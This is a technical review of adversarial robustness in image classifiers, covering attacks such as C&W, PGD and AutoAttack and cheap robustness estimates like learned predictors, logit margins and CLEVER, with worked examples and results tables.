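# Using predicted robustness to train or select neural network classifiers

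## What robustness is, how it is measured, and why one would predict it

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Its robustness is the degree to which those assignments stay the same when the input changes slightly. A network can classify more than nine in ten ordinary test images correctly and still fail on all of them after changes that a person would barely notice. Measuring robustness properly takes a lot of computation, so researchers have proposed estimates that need less. Some have also proposed using these estimates to guide training or to choose among candidate networks. Whether this works depends on how accurate the estimates are, and on whether they stay accurate once networks are optimised for them.

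### Adversarial examples, budgets and margins

A classifier with K classes computes K scores, called logits, and picks the class with the highest one. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) shows that changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel can make a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, misclassify images.

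The stated limit, called the perturbation budget, consists of a norm and a size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, is 8/255 in L∞, which means that each colour value may change by up to 8 steps out of 255. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly, but most work uses one of them.

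The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the network classifies differently. For a linear classifier one can work it out by hand. Take two input features and a rule that answers "positive" when w·x + b is above zero, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The input x = (3, 1) scores 3·3 + 4·1 − 5 = 8, so it lies on the positive side. The boundary is the straight line on which the score is zero, and the shortest route to it runs at right angles to that line, along w. The margin is therefore

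|w·x + b| / ||w|| = 8/5 = 1.6,

and the nearest boundary point is (2.04, −0.28). Under the L∞ norm the divisor becomes the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7, and the margin shrinks to 8/7, about 1.14, since an attacker may now move both features by the full amount at once. A margin quoted without its norm means very little.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. An input counts only if the network classifies the unchanged input correctly and the margin exceeds the budget. A network can have a larger average margin than another and still have lower robust accuracy. Suppose network A classifies four images correctly with margins of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0, and network B classifies all four correctly with a margin of 0.6 each. A has the larger average margin, 0.8 against 0.6, but at a budget of 0.5 its robust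 accuracy is 25%, compared with 100% for B.

*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) discusses several threats to a classifier, including worst-case changes to its input, shifts between its training data and the data it later receives, and natural corruptions such as noise, blur and bad weather. The ImageNet-C benchmark contains 75 such corruptions. This report focuses on adversarial robustness because most work on robustness estimates concerns it, and covers corruptions and other shifts where researchers measured them.

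### Attacks and proofs as measuring tools

Minimum-perturbation attacks approximate the margin of one input by searching for the closest adversarial example. The attack that Carlini and Wagner designed, usually shortened to C&W, minimises

||δ|| + c · f(x + δ),

where δ is the change to the image and f is a function that drops to zero or below exactly when the network gives the answer the attacker wants. The constant c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one, and a binary search finds a good value for it. When they compared versions of the attack they ran 20 rounds of that search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, which comes to 200,000 steps for one image and one target class. The result is an upper bound on the margin. An adversarial example at distance 0.9 proves that the margin is at most 0.9, but a closer one may exist. The quality of the search matters a good deal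 here: the best and worst of seven choices for f differed by a factor of three in the size of the changes they led to, and the worst was cross-entropy, the training loss that earlier attacks had mostly used.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack of the same type that requires much less computation. The attack treats the network as if it were linear around the current input, moves to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats from the new point until the network's predicted class changes. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the length of each step as the gap between two logits divided by the norm of the difference between their gradients. This is the same calculation that gave 8/5 in the worked example, with the local slope in place of w. DeepFool also gives an upper bound, but generally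 a looser one, because its path may not end at the closest adversarial example.

Fixed-budget attacks test only whether an adversarial example exists within the budget, without measuring the margin. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the original image, steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, moves the result back inside the budget if it falls outside, and repeats. For an L∞ budget, each step uses only the sign of the gradient. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a 20-step attack on 10,000 test images needs 200,000 of each. The share of images still classified correctly after the attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might cause more errors.

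Croce and Hein (2020) showed how loose that bound can be by re-testing published defences in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their tool, AutoAttack, combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a minimum-perturbation attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which makes random changes and needs no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack allows up to 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 further queries per image. On 48 of 49 networks from recent papers, it found lower robust accuracy than originally reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. No single attack would have been enough, since three of the four each fell at least 59 points short of the best result on at least one network.

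AutoAttack has since become the usual test of robustness. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench listed more than 120 defences with their accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known from any attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on a defence's true robust accuracy, because another attack may lower it further.

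Formal verification tries to prove that no input within the budget changes the network's answer. The share of test inputs for which a proof succeeds is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Attacks cannot provide this bound, because failing to find an adversarial example does not mean that there is none, as Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) point out in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, exact verification is NP-complete, and every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods replace the network with a simpler approximation that contains all its possible behaviour, but they fail to certify some inputs that are safe. Marijan and Gotlieb judged verification unable to scale to real networks at the time.

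Where both a proof and an attack are available, together they can confine robust accuracy to a narrow range. One network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, came with a proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32% at an L∞ budget of 0.3. Croce and Hein attacked it and got 93.96%, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.64 points. The original paper's own attacks had given 96.38%. In 2020, no such range was available for CIFAR-10 with large budgets, because networks with provable guarantees were still well behind the most robust networks without them.

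### Gradient masking and adversarial training

Many of the inflated robustness figures that AutoAttack corrected were caused by gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become uninformative and gradient-based attacks and scores therefore overstate its robustness. The scale of the logits alone can cause it. Multiplying every logit by ten doesn't change the network's decisions, so its true robustness stays the same. But it makes the network more confident, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as confidence approaches 100%. With two classes and a gap of 10 between the logits, the factor that multiplies the gradient is about 0.00005. Multiplying the logits by ten widens the gap to 100 and reduces the factor to about 10⁻⁴⁴, which in practice comes out as zero and leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

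Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 network. In its original form, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD failed, but dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack work. Their self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy loss left the unscaled network at 79.67% robust accuracy, barely below its 81.30% on unchanged images, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Weak attacks had earlier made defensive distillation look far more robust than it was. This method, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built attacks that succeeded on every image they tried.

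The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated afresh against the current network. It amounts to solving

min over θ of the average of [ max over ||δ|| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, ε for the budget, y for the correct class and L for the loss. Each update has two stages. PGD first looks for changes to the current batch of images that raise the loss, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. With ten PGD steps, an update takes about eleven forward and backward passes where ordinary training takes one. Croce and Hein found in 2020 that the most robust defences they tested all relied on variations of this method.

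Training against a single-step attack instead of a ten-step one takes less computation, but it often leads to what Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, and others call catastrophic overfitting. The network still resists the single-step attack, but its resistance to multi-step attacks collapses. Lin attributes this to shortcuts that bypass genuine robustness. A single-step attack can serve as a quick approximation of a stronger one, but training against it makes it unreliable as a measure of robustness.

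### Three ways to estimate robustness cheaply

Choosing among many networks takes a lot of computation. A search over 1,000 candidate architectures would need 1,000 runs of adversarial training before the first evaluation. Even a per-image measurement on one trained network is slow. *Predicted Robustness as QoS for Deep Neural Network Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that the C&W attack takes between 33 minutes and 12 hours on 5,000 images, while a network that predicts the result takes less than 0.2 seconds. Researchers have looked for ways to avoid running attacks for almost as long as the attacks have existed. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) proposed a formula for how hard an input would be to attack, so that a defender could spot weak inputs in advance.

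The term "robustness estimate" covers any number that takes little compute to produce and is used in place of a strong attack or a formal proof. These estimates differ in how they are computed and how they fail.

A robustness predictor is a model trained to estimate robustness. Researchers first run the computationally intensive measurement on a sample of inputs or networks, then train the predictor on the results. For example, *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (2020) measures how often a network stays accurate on natural variations of each training image, labels the image strong or weak accordingly, and trains a small model to predict the label from the network's second-to-last layer. A predictor can be no better than the attack that produced its training labels, and it may fail on inputs or networks unlike those it was trained on.

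A robustness score is computed by applying a formula to the network, without a second model. The first step of DeepFool is one such score, which gives the exact margin of a linear classifier and an approximate margin for any other. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) compared this approximation with C&W margins on 1,000 validation images and judged it adequate even for ImageNet networks. Other scores are meant to rate a whole network, such as CLEVER, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) derives from an estimated lower bound on the margin. A zero-cost proxy scores a network before any training to predict how it will perform afterwards. Scores that use gradients are also subject to gradient masking.

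The third option is to measure robustness directly but with less computation, using a weaker attack, fewer test images or a shorter training run. The error from using fewer images is the easiest to predict, because it follows from sampling theory. On 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is precise enough to tell a robust network from a fragile one, but the second and third most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the AutoAttack evaluation at 8/255 were only 1.1 points apart. A weaker attack or a shorter run introduces an error that may not average out, because it may favor some networks over others.

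### How to compare an estimate with a measurement

Papers usually report the quality of an estimate as a correlation. The Pearson coefficient is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 only when the points lie on a rising straight line. To choose a network, one only needs the estimate to put the candidates in the right order, and rank correlation measures how well it does this. Spearman's rho is the Pearson coefficient computed on ranks. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of networks that the two measures put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

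A table in *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification* (Mu and Lim, 2024) reports two measures of robustness for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in seven ways. One is the share of inputs on which a PGD attack fails. The other is a lower estimate of the share of inputs for which fewer than one in 10,000 randomly sampled nearby points fool the network.

| Training method | PGD attack fails (%) | Random changes rarely succeed (%) |
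|---|---|---|
| Probabilistically robust learning | 0.71 | 90.63 |
| Ordinary, with data augmentation | 1.08 | 84.15 |
| Ordinary | 1.25 | 84.20 |
| Adversarial, single-step | 43.50 | 83.50 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 47.07 | 82.90 |
| TRADES (adversarial variant) | 48.54 | 79.12 |
| MART (adversarial variant) | 48.90 | 80.21 |

The seven networks form 21 pairs, and the two measures rank only two of those pairs in the same order (the two ordinary networks, and TRADES and MART). They rank the other 19 in opposite orders, so Kendall's tau is (2 − 19)/21, or −0.81. Spearman's rho is −0.93 and the Pearson coefficient is −0.73. Both measures are called robustness, yet somebody who picked the best network by one would get the worst or nearly the worst by the other. This can happen because adversarial examples can be very rare among random changes and still easy for an attacker to find. An estimate of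 robustness can therefore be right or wrong only relative to a stated target. For adversarial robustness, the target is the worst case within the budget, which random sampling near an input can easily miss.

### The argument for training or selecting on an estimate

Wang and colleagues suggest in passing that developers could use predicted robustness as a quality measure during training to obtain a better network. They tested the accuracy of the predictions and the detection of adversarial examples, but not this suggestion. The suggestion and similar proposals that use scores or measurements that need less computation can work only if four premises are true.

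1. The estimate tracks true robustness. This is less safe than it sounds, even for measures with a sensible rationale. Software testers proposed coverage, the extent to which a set of test inputs exercises a network's neurons, as a sign of quality. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found what its title states, whether it used Pearson or Spearman coefficients, and in one family of networks the correlations often had the opposite sign from those in the others.

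2. The estimate ranks competing networks correctly. An estimate may follow robustness well from one image to the next within a single network and still misjudge which of two networks is better. It may also be right about most networks and wrong about the one it puts first, which is the one that gets chosen. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. Their self-adjusting PGD attack with cross-entropy loss, used alone, puts first a network that appears to keep 89.48% robust accuracy. Under the full AutoAttack that network keeps 0.00%, while the best of the 25 keeps 59.53%. The selection regret, meaning the robust accuracy lost by taking the network ranked first instead of the truly best one, is the whole 59.53 points.

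3. The estimate stays valid when networks are selected or trained on it. Correlations usually come from networks that nobody had optimised for the estimate. Training on it rewards any change that raises the number, including changes that leave real robustness where it was, such as larger logits for a score that reads confidence as safety. Selection applies the same pressure more gently, by favouring the candidates whose scores are too high by accident. Catastrophic overfitting is one known failure of this kind, and *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) had reported a milder one: networks fine-tuned to improve their robustness can overfit to the adversarial examples used in the process.

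4. The advantage survives full training and a strong independent attack. A candidate that leads after a tenth of the training, or before any, may not lead at the end. The final comparison also needs an attack that played no part in the selection, since a network chosen for resisting 20-step PGD has had every chance to profit from the weaknesses of 20-step PGD. An improvement that appears only in the estimate, or only under the attack that supplied the estimate's training labels, is no evidence of a more robust network.

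## Predicting the robustness of each input with a second network

Wang and colleagues designed their predictor for classifiers already in use. A phone app, for example, would receive with each answer a number showing how much the image would have to change to alter that answer. The C&W attack can compute this number, but too slowly for an app, so they trained a second network to estimate it.

### How the predictor works

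The procedure starts from a finished classifier and has four steps.

1. Run the L2 version of C&W on a sample of the classifier's training images, and record the size of the smallest successful change to each image. This number is the label.
2. Pass the same images through the classifier and record the outputs of its second-to-last layer. These are the features.
3. Train a small fully connected network to predict the label from the features.
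4. For a new image, run the classifier as usual and feed the outputs of the second-to-last layer to the predictor.

For a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-10, the predictor takes the 2,048 features from the classifier's second-to-last layer and passes them through layers of 256, 256 and 10 units to a single output. These features are a sensible input because the classifier computes its logits directly from them, as weighted sums. An image close to a class boundary in this layer may also be close to one in pixel space. Adding features from earlier layers made little difference. The correlation with C&W rose from 0.95 to 0.96 at best on one MNIST network and fell from 0.83 to 0.80 on a CIFAR-10 network.

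For each of eight classifiers, Wang and colleagues trained a predictor on 10,000 pairs of features and labels and tested it on 1,000 pairs from the test set. For ImageNet, they used 100,000 training pairs and a larger predictor. For comparison, they fitted a polynomial that converts the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, into a margin. SVHN, in the table, is a set of photographs of house numbers.

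| Dataset | Classifier | Pearson, predictor | Pearson, confidence | Predictor's mean absolute error | Mean C&W margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 1.30 |
| MNIST | LeNet-4 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 1.40 |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 1.37 |
| SVHN | VGG-16 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| SVHN | ResNet-50 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
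| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 39.46 | 116.64 |

The predictor's error is about a tenth of the average margin on MNIST and about a third on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the predictor is far better than confidence, which hardly separated the images on the ResNet-50 because it was 1.0 for most of them. The advantage is much smaller on ImageNet, where a deeper predictor trained on ten times as many labels achieved 0.67 and confidence achieved 0.61. Confidence also requires no attacks once the polynomial is fitted.

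### What the labels measure

All these correlations use margins measured with C&W, which gives only an upper bound on the true margin. To check whether the choice of attack mattered much, Wang and colleagues compared C&W with DeepFool and with BIM, an attack that repeats small gradient-sign steps until the predicted class changes. On LeNet-5, the three sets of margins correlated at 0.85 to 0.92. On VGG-19, the correlations were 0.76 for C&W and BIM, 0.73 for C&W and DeepFool, and 0.60 for DeepFool and BIM.

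The predictor for VGG-19 correlates with C&W at 0.90, more closely than either of the other attacks does. Some of what it has learned may therefore be specific to C&W. Much of the disagreement between the attacks could also come from the other two, since C&W is usually the strongest. Wang and colleagues used only C&W margins as labels. The smallest margin found by any of the three attacks would be a safer label, because each attack gives an upper bound on the true margin and the smallest bound is the closest to it.

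Another of their experiments suggests how much the choice of attack can matter. They trained a detector on the same kind of features to separate C&W adversarial examples from ordinary images. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, when an adversarial example was paired with an ordinary image, the detector gave the adversarial example the more suspicious score in 98% of pairs for C&W, 72% for BIM and 66% for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

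### What it would cost to train or select with it

Wang and colleagues propose in a single sentence, without testing the idea, that the predicted value could serve as a "quality measurement during the training process". Their conclusion adds that one could train the predictor together with the classifier, which they also did not try.

In the published timings, C&W took 44,129 seconds to attack 5,000 CIFAR-10 images on the ResNet-50, or 8.8 seconds per image. At that rate, labelling 10,000 images to train a predictor would take roughly 24.5 hours. Attacking 1,000 test images directly would take about two and a half hours and would give the actual C&W margins rather than estimates. For 20 candidate networks, the direct comparison would take about 49 hours, while labelling images for the predictors would take about 490.

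A faster attack wouldn't make the predictor more worthwhile, because it would speed up both methods equally. With this design, the predictor saves time only if it estimates one unchanged network's robustness on more than about 10,000 images. A deployed classifier meets this condition because it may process millions of images, but a candidate in a comparison rarely does.

The predictor is difficult to use within a training run because the weights change with every update. Its inputs are the outputs of a particular layer, and what those outputs represent depends on the weights. A predictor fitted early in training therefore goes out of date, though Wang and colleagues did not measure how fast. Refitting it once per pass through the data, for 100 passes, would take about 2,450 hours of C&W attacks. Adversarial training with PGD needs no predictor, so it avoids this computation.

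One also cannot fit a predictor to the first candidate and reuse it on the others. The VGG-19 has 512 features and the ResNet-50 has 2,048. Even in two training runs of the same architecture, the same unit generally has different roles.

### From single images to whole networks

Selecting a network requires one number per network, and the obvious choice is the average predicted margin. Wang and colleagues measured average C&W margins of 0.96, 0.96 and 0.93 for three VGG-16 networks with 71.71%, 82.16% and 93.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The predictor's error on a single image was 0.20 to 0.22 for these networks, about seven times the largest gap between their average margins.

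The predictor could still be useful for comparing networks, because the error of an average can be much smaller than the error on one image. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. A mean absolute error of 0.20 then corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.25. Over 1,000 images, the standard error of the average is 0.25/√1000, or about 0.008, and the standard error of the difference between two networks is about 0.011. A gap of 0.03 would be nearly three times that.

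Systematic errors do not average out in this way. If one network's predictor is 0.04 too low on every image and another's is accurate, the two networks can be ranked in the wrong order however many images one uses. Such a bias could easily arise here, because the predictor learns from images on which the classifier was trained, and a classifier that overfits may have larger margins on those images than on new ones. The correlation would not reveal the bias, since adding a constant to every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. Wang and colleagues report errors for single images but not for the average, so the size of any bias is unknown.

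The average margin also has problems as a basis for choosing a network. Here, both less accurate networks have a larger average margin than the one with 93.59% accuracy. The margin also depends on how each network scales its input. On the same dataset, the VGG-16 has an average margin of 0.93 and the VGG-19 has one of 0.32, but the VGG-16's code divides pixel values by their standard deviation, which increases every distance. Comparing the two would first require converting the margins to the same units.

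### Predicting which images are vulnerable on an unseen network

Attacking each new network takes most of the computation, so it would help if labels from old networks also applied to new ones. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For each of 10,000 validation images, they used FGSM to find the smallest change that fooled each of three networks (a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet). They called an image attackable if a change below 0.05 in L∞ was enough and robust if it took more than 0.39. They trained a detector with one hidden layer on each network's internal features, then averaged the three detectors' outputs to predict which images would be attackable or robust for a Wide ResNet that had not been used in training the detectors.

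They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that belong to the category) and recall (the share of images in the category that get flagged). A perfect detector scores 1. They compared the detectors with confidence, taken from either the three old networks or the target, and the table gives the better of these two confidence results.

| What the detector should find | CIFAR-10, detector | CIFAR-10, confidence | CIFAR-100, detector | CIFAR-100, confidence |
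|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable on all four networks | 0.682 | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.827 |
| Robust on all four networks | 0.251 | 0.090 | 0.565 | 0.074 |
| Attackable on the target | 0.683 | 0.693 | 0.874 | 0.851 |
| Robust on the target | 0.435 | 0.502 | 0.385 | 0.161 |
| Attackable on the target only | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The detector was clearly better than confidence at finding images that are robust on every network. It did about as well as confidence at finding attackable images, and confidence did better in both categories on the CIFAR-10 target. When Raina and Gales replaced FGSM with an eight-step PGD attack, they lowered the thresholds to 0.03 and 0.10. The detector's F1 score for images robust on all four networks then fell to 0.048 on CIFAR-10 and 0.233 on CIFAR-100, while the F1 score for confidence stayed below 0.01. F1 depends on how common a category is, so the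 drop alone does not show that the detector became less accurate. The lower thresholds show that FGSM changed many images far more than necessary.

The last row of the table matters most for choosing a network. Images that are attackable on the target but on none of the other three are rare, and neither method could find them. More fundamentally, the detector's output does not depend on the target network. Every candidate would get the same score, so the detector can rank images but not candidates.

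Raina and Gales did test that use. They ranked the CIFAR-10 validation images by predicted attackability, attacked only a fraction of them, and trained the already trained Wide ResNet further on the resulting adversarial examples. For comparison, they chose images at random or by the uncertainty of the target's own predictions. Selecting images with the detector gave the most robust network at every fraction, as measured by the share of test images on which PGD could fool the network at a budget of 0.03. Attacking 40% of the images was enough for gains they describe as competitive.

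This is direct evidence that a robustness predictor can help in training, though it covers one network and one dataset. The paper reports results only under PGD, a kind of attack that has often overstated robustness, and not under AutoAttack. The ranked images were also the validation images on which Raina and Gales had trained the detector. They had run FGSM on 10,000 images for each of three other networks to avoid attacking 6,000 images on the target, so the method saves computation only when several later networks use the same ranking.

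Other work confirms that some images are more robust than others across different networks. In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues downloaded a million photographs from Flickr for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Three networks all classified 434,337 of them correctly, but only 15,554 of these stayed correctly classified on all three after a PGD attack with a budget of 0.01. They then tested these robust images on other networks that they had not used to select them. Under the same attack, MobileNet, ShuffleNet and MnasNet kept 55.4%, 41.3% and 57.9% accuracy on the robust images, compared with zero on a set of non-robust images.

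Pestana and colleagues propose using machine learning to predict an image's robustness, so that researchers can check whether a test set contains too many easy images. This is useful when two papers report results on different ImageNet subsets, since the subset with more robust images will make the defence tested on it look better. When somebody compares candidate networks on the same images, the mix of easy and hard images is the same for each, so any difference in results comes from the networks. A prediction based on the image alone cannot predict that difference.

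### Natural variations, where labels cost little

Attacks account for nearly all the computation needed for labelling, so the tradeoff is different when the threat is an ordinary variation such as a slight rotation. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray generated 50 neighbours of each image by rotating it by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to three pixels in each direction. They then measured neighbour accuracy, the share of these neighbours that the network classified correctly. They called an image weak if its neighbour accuracy was below a cutoff of 0.75 or 0.50.

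Their first tool, DeepRobust-W, uses a four-layer network to predict these labels from the classifier's features, much as Wang and colleagues predict margins. Its F1 score over three datasets and three architectures averaged 0.77 at the higher cutoff and 0.61 at the lower one. Using low confidence to predict the labels worked poorly. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, this method scored 0.38, compared with 0.79 for DeepRobust-W, because the ResNet gave high confidence to many images that it misclassified after a small rotation. DeepRobust-W averaged 0.58 on three networks that steer a simulated car when rain and fog were added to road scenes.

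The features contain this information because weak images tend to lie between classes. Zhong, Tian and Ray divided each image's feature-space distance from the centre of its own class by its distance from the centre of the nearest other class. On a CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, this ratio averaged 0.80 for weak images and 0.56 for strong ones. Weakness is also partly shared between networks. For 60% of CIFAR-10 images and 81% of SVHN images, neighbour accuracy differed by less than 0.2 between any two of the networks.

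DeepRobust-W still needs new labels for each network, but computing them takes very little time. Generating and classifying one neighbour took about 0.031 milliseconds on CIFAR-10, so 50 neighbours for each of 50,000 training images would take about 78 seconds. By the same arithmetic, measuring neighbour accuracy directly on all 10,000 test images would take about 16 seconds, so there is no reason to predict it when choosing between networks. The predictor is useful only for new images whose correct class is unknown.

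The second tool, DeepRobust-B, has no second network. It generates 15 neighbours of a new image, classifies them and computes

λ = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²,

where p₁ is the share of neighbours assigned to class 1, and so on for all K classes. If all neighbours receive the same class, λ is 1. If two out of five images go to one class, two to another and one to a third, it is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36. DeepRobust-B flags an image as weak when λ falls below a threshold set on labelled data. The average F1 score was 0.97 at the 0.75 cutoff and 0.73 at the 0.50 cutoff, better than DeepRobust-W in both cases.

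λ measures whether the answers agree, without checking that they are right. This works well for a reasonably accurate network that nobody has optimised for λ. Used as a training target, it would be easy to exploit, because a classifier that assigns every image to the same class gets a perfect score of 1.

### Reading the margin from the logits

A simpler way to avoid labels is to use the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, which the classifier already computes. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), asked when this gap can stand in for the input margin. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they studied networks trained for robustness, because nearly every image is vulnerable in a fragile network and there is little point in looking for the vulnerable ones.

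The logit margin has a geometric meaning in feature space. If w_i and w_j are the final-layer weights for classes i and j, the distance from an image's features to the boundary between these classes is

(logit i − logit j) / ||w_i − w_j||.

When the weight vectors of all classes are equally far apart, the divisor is the same for every pair of classes, so the logit margin is proportional to the distance from the nearest boundary in feature space. Using the exact distance instead of the logit margin made little difference in their experiments.

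Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if the step from pixel space to feature space preserves the order of the margins, so that for any two images, the one with the larger input margin also has the larger logit margin. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the logit margin to separate vulnerable images from robust ones perfectly at every perturbation budget.

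A small example shows why the two margins must rank images in the same order. Image A has an input margin of 0.02 and a logit margin of 3, while image B has an input margin of 0.04 and a logit margin of 2. At a budget of 0.03, only A is vulnerable, but any cutoff on the logit margin high enough to flag A also flags B. If the two rankings agree for all images, a cutoff at the logit margin of the vulnerable image with the largest input margin flags every vulnerable image and no others.

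A smooth network isn't necessarily margin-consistent. Smoothness limits how fast the logits can change, which sets a maximum logit margin for a given input margin, but images may fall short of their maximums by different amounts. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency arises when the feature extractor scales distances towards the boundary by about the same factor everywhere. They found correlations that fit this explanation but did not prove it.

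To test how close real networks come to the condition, they estimated input margins on 10,000 test images with the FAB attack and computed Kendall's tau between these and the logit margins. Most of the networks came from RobustBench. Tau was between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of 19 CIFAR-10 networks, between 0.74 and 0.85 for all 13 CIFAR-100 networks, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for five ImageNet networks. At a budget of 8/255, a cutoff high enough to catch 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged 13% to 33% of the robust ones on the 17 CIFAR-10 networks.

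The two exceptions had taus of 0.28 and 0.43, and the same kind of cutoff flagged more than 80% of their robust images. Both came from training methods designed to enlarge input margins. One of them has 63.89% robust accuracy, the third highest of the 19, so the logit margin can fail even on a highly robust network. Two networks are too few to show that margin-based training causes the failure, but they suggest a risk in using the logit margin to weight training examples, because the training method may change the relation the weights depend on.

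For these two networks, Ngnawé and colleagues went back to a learned predictor, training a five-layer network to predict FAB margins from the classifier's features. They used 5,000 training images, 1,000 of them held back for validation. Tau rose from 0.28 to 0.57 for one network and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other, and the share of robust images flagged by mistake fell to 51% and 33%. The improvement is large, but it again requires attacking thousands of images for each network.

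Logit margins cannot be compared directly between networks, even margin-consistent ones. The cutoff that catches 95% of vulnerable images was 1.20 on one CIFAR-10 network and 11.04 on another, so a logit margin of 5 would mark an image as safe on the first and vulnerable on the second. The first network is also more robust, with 51.06% robust accuracy against 36.91%, so choosing the network with larger logit margins could mean choosing the less robust one.

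Ngnawé and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating each network separately. They attack 500 random test images and find the logit margin that best matches the budget. They then estimate robust accuracy by counting how many of the 10,000 test images the network classifies correctly with a logit margin above that value. Averaged over ten random subsets, the estimate differed from the published AutoAttack figure by 1.0 to 3.1 points on the 17 consistent CIFAR-10 networks, with a median of 1.4. On the two exceptions, it differed by 14.7 and 11.1 points.

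A simpler method is to attack 500 random images and report the share that survives. When robust accuracy is near 50%, sampling theory gives an average error of about 1.8 points. Reducing this to 1.4 points would take about 800 images, so using the logit margins saves roughly 300 attacks per network. However, the logit margins can give a large error on a network that is not margin-consistent. An error of 11.1 points on the network with 63.89% robust accuracy would move it from third place to first if the estimate were too high, or to tenth if it were too low.

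## Scoring a whole trained network by formula

Choosing between networks requires a score that is comparable across them. Logit margins are not, because networks scale their logits differently, and Ngnawé and colleagues could correct for this only by attacking some images on every network. Several researchers have proposed formulas that score a trained network without running a standard attack. The formulas differ mainly in how they use a network's outputs to infer the effect of changes to its input, and most of their errors arise in that step.

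### Dividing the logit gap by the steepest slope

CLEVER, introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, starts from a bound on the input margin. Let g(x) be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of some other class. The network cannot switch to the other class until g has fallen to zero. If L is the steepest slope of g anywhere within a distance R of the image, then moving the image by a distance d lowers g by at most L·d. No change smaller than

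min( g(x)/L, R )

can therefore cause the switch. The smallest such value over all the other classes is a lower bound on the margin. L is known as the local Lipschitz constant. For an L2 budget it is the largest Euclidean length of the gradient, and for an L∞ budget the largest sum of the gradient's absolute entries.

A network with one input feature and two classes might have the gap g(x) = 4 − x². At x = 1 the gap is 3, and the nearest boundary is at x = 2, so the margin is 1. The slope has size 2|x|. With R = 2, x ranges from −1 to 3, the steepest slope in that range is 6, and CLEVER's bound is 3/6 = 0.5. DeepFool's first step uses only the slope at x = 1, which is 2, and gives 3/2 = 1.5, more than the true margin. CLEVER's bound is too low here because it is calculated as if the slope were 6 all the way to the boundary.

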